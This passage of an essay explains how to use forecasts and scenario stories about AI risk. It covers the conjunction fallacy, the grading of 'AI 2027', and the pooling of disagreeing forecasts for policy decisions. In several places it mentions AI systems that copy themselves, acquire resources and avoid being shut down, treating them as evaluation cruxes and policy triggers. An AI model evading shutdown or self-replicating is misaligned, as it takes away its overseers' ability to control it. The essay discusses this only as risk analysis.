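Experiments support the narrower claim that stories help people think of more possibilities. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people told an event had definitely happened came up with more reasons for it than people told that it might. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that working through scenarios made people less swayed by how a choice was worded. Neither study followed organisations facing real threats.

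### Why a detailed story feels likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

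An invasion and a suspension together cannot be likelier than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both contains a suspension. Yet the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Each forecaster in the Istanbul experiment saw only one statement. This rules out an explanation critics have offered for some other versions, in which people see both statements and may read the shorter one as "a suspension *without* an invasion". A better objection is that the mistake depends on the wording. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, about 65% of people made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% when they estimated how many people out of a hundred fitted each description.

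Scenario planning can produce the same error in specialists. In his 2005 book on political experts, Tetlock described asking them to work through several scenarios for a country's future. They raised the probability of each outcome as they imagined how it might happen, until the total was well over 100%. The open-minded foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs. An organisation that uses scenarios to widen its thinking should therefore get its probabilities separately, preferably from people who did not write the scenarios.

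The arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a story needs five things to happen: a company builds a dangerous AI model, criminals steal it, they use it to attack a power grid, the attack works, and the government fails to restore power within a week. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

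A reader who finds every step of the story plausible will probably think the whole story is likely, although it is twice as likely not to happen as to happen.

That 33% is only the chance that a week-long power cut happens in the way this story describes. If there is also a 20% chance of such a power cut when some step in the story fails, the total chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2 ≈ 46%. An adviser who only multiplies the story's steps will underestimate the danger.

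Splitting an outcome into steps can also mislead by making it seem too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. If Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each one, his chance of winning the nomination was about 2%. He won it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived two stages is probably stronger than expected, so his chances at the later ones should be higher. If they rise to 80% at each of the last four, his overall chance becomes 0.5² × 0.8⁴ ≈ 10%.

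Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 about a different habit, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. An author decides everything that happens in a story, so the plot of *The Terminator* is not evidence of what AI will do. People rarely claim that it is, but they start discussions of AI with the film, even if only to argue that the future will be different. They then debate whether robots will rebel and don't consider possibilities that no film has shown.

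In a 2002 paper on the risk of human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we probably overestimate events that make a good story, because our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels. He called this "good-story bias". Nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Yet Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots. So the bias also leads us to underestimate dangers that make dull stories, and an official who only discounts exciting scenarios will still neglect the dull ones.

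### "It sounds like science fiction"

None of this justifies dismissing an idea because it has appeared in fiction. Writers have imagined many technologies, some of which arrived and some of which did not. Suppose novels had described 90% of the inventions that later changed the world and 90% of the proposed inventions that never worked. Learning that an invention had appeared in a novel should then neither raise nor lower our estimate of its chance of success.

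In 1933 physicists had sound technical reasons to doubt that anyone could build an atomic bomb, but the fact that H. G. Wells had described one in a novel was not a sound reason for doubt.

AI forecasters have met the same objection. In her interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) says many readers of his scenarios asked why they should trust a science fiction story. Kokotajlo agrees that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. He writes stories anyway because the exercise can change his mind in either direction. Sometimes he expects an outcome, tries to write out how it would happen, and finds plot holes he cannot fix. At other times he writes out an outcome he had dismissed as crazy and finds that each step makes sense.

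Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people built good forecasting records on AI by taking trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. That fits what happened to the cautious forecasters of AI progress. But the people with good records were working from data, and an idea that sounds like fiction deserves much less confidence when no measurements support it.

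### *What 2026 Looks Like*

A story can be evidence about its author's judgement if it makes claims that readers can later check. Kokotajlo wrote such a story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He described how he expected 2022 to go, then assumed that it had gone that way and described 2023, and continued year by year to 2026.

Much of what he predicted about the technology came true. He expected chatbots to become popular and AI companies to earn back the cost of training their models by 2023. He also thought developers would make models write "notes to self" before answering and would then combine them into teams, much as developers now do with reasoning models and agents. He called 2026 the age of the AI assistant.

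An outside grader checked the first three years in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), using Arb's marks for right, wrong and in between:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Nineteen of the 35 claims (54%) were right. The share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year's forecast builds on the one before. The grader spent only about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition and did not grade a simple forecast for comparison, such as one that assumed trends would continue.

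Claims about technology were more accurate than claims about society. Kokotajlo had predicted a flood of AI propaganda and, by 2026, an internet split into separate systems for people with different politics. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, but added that only the people who run bot farms and social networks know how much of it there is. He was also too optimistic about how fast companies could build chip factories. He correctly predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

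Kokotajlo's story may stand out partly by luck, because he wrote it for a workshop where other people also wrote stories, and nobody seems to have graded theirs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year after he published the story, and people noticed how well it was holding up. Luck alone is unlikely to explain nineteen hits, but a fair test needs a story that people picked out before they knew how it would turn out.

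The 2021 story is better evidence for the first use of fiction, finding issues that nobody has listed. One passage describes chatbots and their users gradually coming to share a view of what chatbots are and what they want. Kokotajlo says nobody was asking about this at the time, and that he thought of the question only because he had reached that point in the story. AI companies now have to decide how their models should talk about themselves.

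### *AI 2027* and the pace of progress

The sequel, *AI 2027*, does pass that test, because it was famous before anyone could grade it. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates its programming early in 2027, and by the end of that year its AI far surpasses people at everything. The story contains many numbers, so the team could check them.

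*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates how fast events moved compared with the story. A pace of 1 means that events are happening as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, for example, the leading AI companies reach valuations of $500bn in June 2025. In reality, OpenAI was worth $300bn in April and reached $500bn in October. Growth that was predicted to take two or three months therefore took about six, a pace of between a third and a half.

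| Claim | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They then averaged the results within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and averaged the categories. This gave a pace of 0.58 to 0.66, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

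The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure, because they think computing power is a weaker measure of progress than what the models can do.

One result depended on which version of the forecast the authors graded. METR's time horizon for software tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of their forecasting model that matched the story's dates. But the graph they originally published contained an error, and measured against that curve, growth was only 0.66 times the predicted pace. Readers in 2025 had seen only that graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published story.

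By July 2026 the preliminary estimate was about 75%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the type of average. Events may have moved somewhat closer to the story, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the update left out some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the story had been much too optimistic.

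Outsiders can judge a scenario's accuracy more generously than its authors do. Around the start of October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that progress was only about a month behind the scenario. That meant about five months of predicted progress in six months, or 83% of the predicted pace, well above the pace the scenario's authors measured at the end of the year.

The authors estimate when an event will happen by dividing the time it takes in the story by the actual pace of progress relative to the story. An event 20 months into the story would take about 27 months at 75% of the story's pace (20 / 0.75) and about 33 months at 60% (20 / 0.6). They therefore expect an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers to arrive in mid-2027 at the faster pace and early 2028 at the slower one. This method extrapolates from the story as if it were a trend, so it works only if the story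 gets the relative timing of the remaining events right.

Most of what the authors have checked so far belongs to the part of the story in which AI improves steadily. The grades are therefore little evidence about the later part that alarmed readers, in which AI speeds up its own development and progress accelerates sharply. In the earlier example of a story with five steps at 80% each, the chance of the whole story rises from 33% to 0.8³ ≈ 51% once the first two steps have come true, but the last three may be no more likely than before. The correct predictions are a reason to trust the authors more on technical matters, and some of that trust should carry over to their forecast of the acceleration, even though that forecast is still untested.

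Politics was again the weaker part. In the story, China merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The largest numerical error was about public opinion, because the authors' chosen survey showed no increase in concern about AI. They now suspect that they picked a poor measure, since AI seems far more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but forecasters also have a motive to blame the measure when a prediction fails.

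Claims without numbers are easier to grade leniently. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated the story's warning about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the danger ratings of their models. Anthropic had done so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the higher rating was needed. That is weaker evidence than showing that a model could give terrorists substantial help.

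Many readers also took the title of *AI 2027* for its authors' best guess. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that when the scenario came out, Lifland, one of its main authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for an AI that surpasses the best human programmers, about three years later than in the story. The scenario described one plausible future in detail, and a minister who planned for 2027 because of it would have been relying on a date that Lifland thought was probably too early.

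### Rules for working with a story

Suppose a health minister reads a story in which criminals use AI to shut down most of the country's hospitals in 2029. The story is well written and frightens the minister.

The minister's staff should first write several other stories. In one, the attacker is a foreign government instead of criminals. In another, hospitals use AI to find and repair the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. A third might have no newsworthy attack, only small failures in badly tested software that slowly make care worse. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners tend to settle on futures that are comfortable and seem probable, so at least one story should be inconvenient for the people who commissioned it. If the same precaution, such as keeping paper records and offline backups, helps in most of the stories, the minister can act on it without deciding which story is right.

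Next, the staff should extract every claim that has a date or could be given one. "Criminals increasingly rely on AI" is too vague to test, so they could replace it with "By 31 December 2027, the national cybersecurity agency will have confirmed an attack on a hospital that AI agents carried out without human help." They should list claims about technology, timing and people's reactions separately, because both of Kokotajlo's stories were more accurate about technology than about people's reactions.

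Each link then needs its own estimate, which should assume that the earlier links have happened and ideally come from someone who has not read the story. Security specialists might give an 80% chance that criminals will have capable enough AI by 2029, police analysts a 60% chance that they would then aim it at hospitals, and hospital engineers a 30% chance that such an attack would close most of the hospitals. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 14%. The staff should also add the chance of reaching the same result by another route, and ask whether success at an early step would make the later ones more likely.

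It helps to check which link the answer depends on most. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's influential model of AI timelines. The model got computing costs and spending about right but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based mostly on one paper about an easy task. The real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about 4 times better at the assumed rate and about 240 times better at the real one, a gap large enough to throw off the whole forecast. In the hospital story, the weakest link is the engineers' 30% estimate, and testing a few hospitals' backup systems would improve it more than another month of debate about AI.

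Finally, the staff should write down what would show that the story is wrong, and by when. They will find this much easier to agree on before anyone's budget depends on the story. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone relying on a story in which powerful AI arrives late should revise it if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. For the hospital story, the minister could decide that the ministry will stop planning around it if no attack of this kind has succeeded anywhere by the end of 2027 and tested hospitals can restore their systems within a day.

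## Combining forecasts that disagree and deciding what to do

Careful forecasters can differ nearly eightfold about the same danger, and officials usually have to act before events show who is right. A sensible way to proceed is:

1. Check that the forecasts answer the same question.
2. Find the belief that accounts for most of the gap.
3. Allow for each forecaster's incentives and record.
4. Pool the forecasts into one figure.
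5. See whether the decision depends on the disagreement that is left.

A rough version of step 5 is worth doing at the start, because if the lowest and highest forecasts lead to the same decision, nobody needs to resolve the disagreement.

### Are the forecasts comparable?

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median forecast of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. Both groups answered the same question, so it makes sense to combine their figures. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up study in which people worried about AI gave 20%, but it would be a mistake to include that figure. The study asked about "existential catastrophe", which also covers a collapse lasting a million years. More importantly, the organisers recruited these people because they expected their forecasts to be above 10%.

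Forecasts can also differ in what they assume about policy. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts during the study, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. Those three forecasts already allow for some of the precautions an official may be considering. Anyone who then lowers them by a further tenth to account for a new law may be counting its effect twice. It is safer to ask each forecaster to estimate the risk both with and without the law.

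### Finding the belief behind the gap

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast and sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The distinction is useful because each kind of disagreement needs a different response. Organisers can reword a definition, look up a fact and sometimes test a causal claim, but they can't settle a moral disagreement with a forecast.

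The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the XPT. The 11 worried participants were specialists found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views, and looked for "cruxes", events that would change their forecasts if they happened by about 2030. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising.

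The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to the news, since GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were beginning to respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that misunderstanding or different expectations for the next few years explained the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

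The groups differed much more about the long run. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated.

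The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the study cannot show what divides AI experts in general. It also tested the sceptics harder than the worried group. The sceptics read arguments for worrying about AI before they began, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours of work, compared with 31 for the worried group.

Adversarial collaborations between academics seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. But academics can often run an experiment together, which nobody can do for extinction. An official who commissions such a debate about AI should expect to learn what the participants disagree about, and should not wait for them to agree.

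### Allowing for incentives and records

A forecaster's stake in the answer is a reason to give the forecast less weight, but it rarely shows how much to adjust the estimate. A regulator who halves every AI company's estimate of danger, on the theory that warnings attract investors, is choosing the new figure arbitrarily.

A long record of forecasts can justify correcting a forecaster's odds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider forecasters who consistently exaggerate, giving odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies only 4 to 1. Taking the square root of their odds undoes the exaggeration. But establishing such a habit requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has a record like that on extinction.

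Forecasters' records on related questions help a little in setting weights. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So a specialist may deserve extra weight on one question but not on a similar-sounding one. Where organisers have suitable seed questions, they can use them to test forecasters and set weights from the results. In the XPT's early results, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so equal weights are a reasonable starting point.

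### Rules for pooling

The simplest rule is the mean. For *n* forecasts it is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. If two people give 30% and 80% to an event that happens, they score 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.265, while their mean forecast of 55% scores 0.2025.

The median is the middle forecast, or the mean of the middle two when the number of forecasts is even. It does not depend on how extreme the outliers are. With only two forecasts it is the same as the mean, so *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which compares ways of pooling forecasts from language models, uses it only for three or more.

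The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). It then takes

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and turns the result back into a probability, O / (1 + O). For 0.38% and 3%, the odds are 0.003815 and 0.03093, which gives

O = √(0.003815 × 0.03093) ≈ 0.01086

or a probability of 1.07%. The mean of the same two forecasts is 1.69%.

Extremising, a technique used by the Good Judgment Project, pushes pooled forecasts away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1. This moves the forecast of a rare danger towards zero. If γ is 1.5, the two XPT forecasts combine to 0.11%, well below either group's own forecast.

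Tammet and colleagues show that the right rule depends on how the forecasts came about:

- If one of several accounts of the world is correct and nobody knows which, the mean is right.
- If the forecasters are repeating the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds is right. It is also right for two forecasters with independent evidence who both exaggerate in the way described above.
- If two well-calibrated forecasters started from the same probability π and then saw independent evidence, the correct combined odds are o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π.

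The formula for independent evidence is very sensitive to π, the starting probability. If both XPT groups had started from 50%, the combined risk estimate would be 0.012%. If they had started from 1%, it would be 1.15%. If they had started from 0.1%, the evidence would have raised both groups' estimates, and the combined estimate would be 10.5%. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns that multiplying the odds without correcting for π counts the starting probability twice.

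People disagree about which rule to use by default. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%, whereas the mean gives each a third. The geometric mean also lets one unreliable person greatly change the result. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the lowest forecast from a sceptic was one in a billion. Adding that forecast to 0.38% and 3% would cut the geometric mean from 1.07% to 0.005%, but the mean only from 1.69% to 1.13%.

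The mean has the opposite weakness. A reply to the post gives the example of nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds seems to do better in practice than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prefers it for combining repeated runs of an AI forecaster, but calls the reason "empirical, not formal". If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the arithmetic mean falls nine percentage points below 95%, and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability about four points below.

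None of this tests the rules on catastrophes with a 1% chance. For the XPT figures, the mean seems the better choice. The two groups spent months reading each other's arguments, so they had much of the same evidence, and they mainly disagreed about what kind of world they live in. The benefit of a precaution also rises in proportion to the probability. But this is a judgement, and a reasonable person could prefer 1.07%.

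### One measure at two prices

Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and set the loss at $100 trillion for illustration, which is roughly a year of world output. The expected benefit is

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion

| Forecast used | Risk | Expected benefit | Worth $20bn? | Worth $150bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $38bn | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.07% | $107bn | Yes | No |
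| Mean | 1.69% | $169bn | Yes | Yes |
| Experts | 3% | $300bn | Yes | Yes |

At $20bn, both groups should approve the measure, so the official doesn't need to resolve their dispute. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued similarly that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

At $150bn, whether the measure is worth buying depends on the pooling rule. The break-even risk is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster were certain. It is 0.2% at a cost of $20bn and 1.5% at $150bn. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the mean, the geometric mean and simple multiplication of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. Officials facing a break-even risk of 1.5% therefore cannot choose a rule using tests that count only whether a pooled forecast was on the right side of 50%.

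The break-even figure of 1.5% also means the official only has to decide whether the experts deserve more than 43% of the weight. Above that, the weighted mean of their 3% and the other forecast of 0.38% exceeds 1.5%.

An official can use the same numbers to work out how much it is worth paying to learn more. If each group is equally likely to be right, approving the $150bn measure gains $19bn on average. If the official could first find out which group was right, they would approve the measure only if the experts were, and would gain $75bn on average (half of the $150bn gain in that case). A definite answer would therefore be worth up to $56bn, the difference between the two averages. If the measure cost $20bn instead, the answer would be worth nothing, because the official would approve the measure either way.

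### Are such sums meaningful?

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to express AI risk, because our uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET calls these two figures Belief and Plausibility and suggests giving policymakers both, since a single figure in between would hide the need to examine the three unseen faces.

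This is a good argument for reporting a range, but the official still has to decide. On the illustrative figures, someone who rejects the $20bn measure is acting as if the risk were below the break-even point of 0.2%, even if they never state a probability. The official only needs to know which side of that point the risk is on, so the exact figure does not matter if the whole range is on one side. If the range includes the break-even point, the official at least knows that the forecasts have not settled the question.

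Someone still has to use judgement to choose the ends of a range. By the end of the adversarial collaboration, the lowest forecast was one in a million, which would make the measure worth only $10m. Officials who require every forecaster to agree will let the most extreme one decide.

The other inputs are as uncertain as the probabilities. If the official also counted future generations and put the loss at $1,000 trillion, even the superforecasters' figure would justify spending $380bn. The one-tenth reduction is a causal forecast, which neither XPT group gave. Prediction markets cannot supply it either because, as Alexander points out, they can pay out only on observable events.

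A more worrying objection is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Sarma and colleagues make this point about arguments for preparing early for AGI. They add that the harm from too much caution is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions never pursued.

One safeguard is to compare a measure with other uses of the money as well as with its own cost. The $20bn AI measure returns $1.90 per dollar if the superforecasters are right and $15 if the experts are. Healy and Malhotra estimated that American spending on disaster preparedness also returned about $15 per dollar. A government that believed the superforecasters should approve the AI measure if it had money for both, but should probably build the flood defences first.

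### Choices that work on either forecast

Officials can often avoid the dispute by finding another option. Suppose a smaller programme costs $10bn and cuts the risk by 4%. Its net benefit, compared with that of the $150bn measure, would be:

| Option | If the risk is 0.38% | If it is 1.07% | If it is 1.69% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10bn programme | +$5bn | +$33bn | +$58bn | +$110bn |
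| $150bn measure | −$112bn | −$43bn | +$19bn | +$150bn |

The smaller programme is now the best choice under either pooling rule, so the choice of mean no longer affects the decision. It is also the most robust option, meaning that it does reasonably well whichever group is right. One way to measure robustness is maximum regret, the most an option could fall short of the best one available. This is $40bn for the smaller programme, $117bn for the larger measure and $150bn for doing nothing. The larger measure becomes the better choice only if the risk is above about 2.3%.

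Robustness depends on which possibilities the official includes. If the risk were one in a million, the $10bn programme would be almost pure waste. With this method, the official does not have to say how likely each forecast is to be right, but must still decide which forecasts to take seriously.

Sarma and colleagues apply the same idea to AGI. They separate investments that make sense whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050 from policies that depend on the date. The first kind includes technical staff in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. The second kind includes strict near-term safety rules, which are based on a short timeline, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which is based on a long one. They recommend stating these assumptions openly so that people know which policies to revisit when the evidence changes.

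The right time to act also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability first appears, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs are lost, but the government has to build the system for paying it years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest timelines are right, many of their proposals would come too late.

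### Triggers fixed in advance

RAND's report makes eight recommendations. Three are about how to use forecasts: structuring scenarios with them instead of planning around a single date, setting triggers for reassessment, and asking how outcomes would change under different policies. The other five are about improving forecasting: a wider mix of methods, independent checks on influential models, continuous independent testing of AI, monitoring fast enough for short timelines, and measurements of how much research AI is doing inside AI companies.

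The report's example triggers are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both need more detail before an official could use them. For instance, someone has to decide how much of a research task AI must do before the task counts as automated.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and governments did not change course dramatically after any of them. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI reaches it. For example, when AI succeeded on the virology test, experts' estimates of the risk did not rise as earlier forecasts had implied they would.

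But a trigger that only starts a discussion gives officials another chance to delay. A compromise is to require officials to decide by a set deadline and to explain any decision not to act. For example, a government might commit that "if an independent evaluator confirms that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the minister will adopt the larger measure within 60 days or publish the reasons for not doing so."

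An official choosing a trigger needs an event that would change the decision, even if it hardly narrows the disagreement. In their adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and if not, would lower it to 0.41%. (These must average to the original figure, since 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.) Even if the crux happened, the sceptic would still be far from someone who says 25%. But 3.37% is above the 2.3% at which the larger measure becomes worthwhile, so the event would make a good trigger.

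### Rules for institutions that use forecasts

Forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Good evidence shows that a stake in the answer distorts judgement, including the experiment in which people read the same lawsuit differently depending on their role. Sarma and colleagues add two recent cases from AI testing. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed only learned this on the day OpenAI announced its o3 results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Neither case proves that independent bodies forecast better, and no study seems to have directly compared their forecasts with those of bodies that have a stake.

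Scoring forecasters has the strongest evidence behind it. The IARPA contest showed that tracking accuracy identifies people and methods that consistently do better, at least on questions that resolve within about a year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) caution in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools also stake their reputations on agreed questions, with a public scorecard to hold them accountable. This idea is sensible, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

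Institutions should also choose their pooling rule before they see the forecasts. Otherwise officials can give a rigorous-sounding justification for the decision they already want, by picking the mean if they support the $150bn measure or the geometric mean if they oppose it.

Requiring government departments to answer warnings would make it harder for them to ignore the warnings quietly. Under American law, when the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule could cover warnings from a government's own foresight staff, whose offices have proved easy to close. Departments adopt most of the board's recommendations, but they might do so without a duty to reply, so the evidence that the duty helps is weak.

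Staff who dissent need protection because they often know about a danger first and have the most to lose by reporting it. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they were fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where the law often lets them collect part of the money the government recovers. This supports paying people who report wrongdoing as well as protecting them. But fraud is illegal and leaves records, whereas an engineer who thinks a new AI model is too dangerous may have only a probability to report, and would not be covered by a law that protects only people who report crimes.
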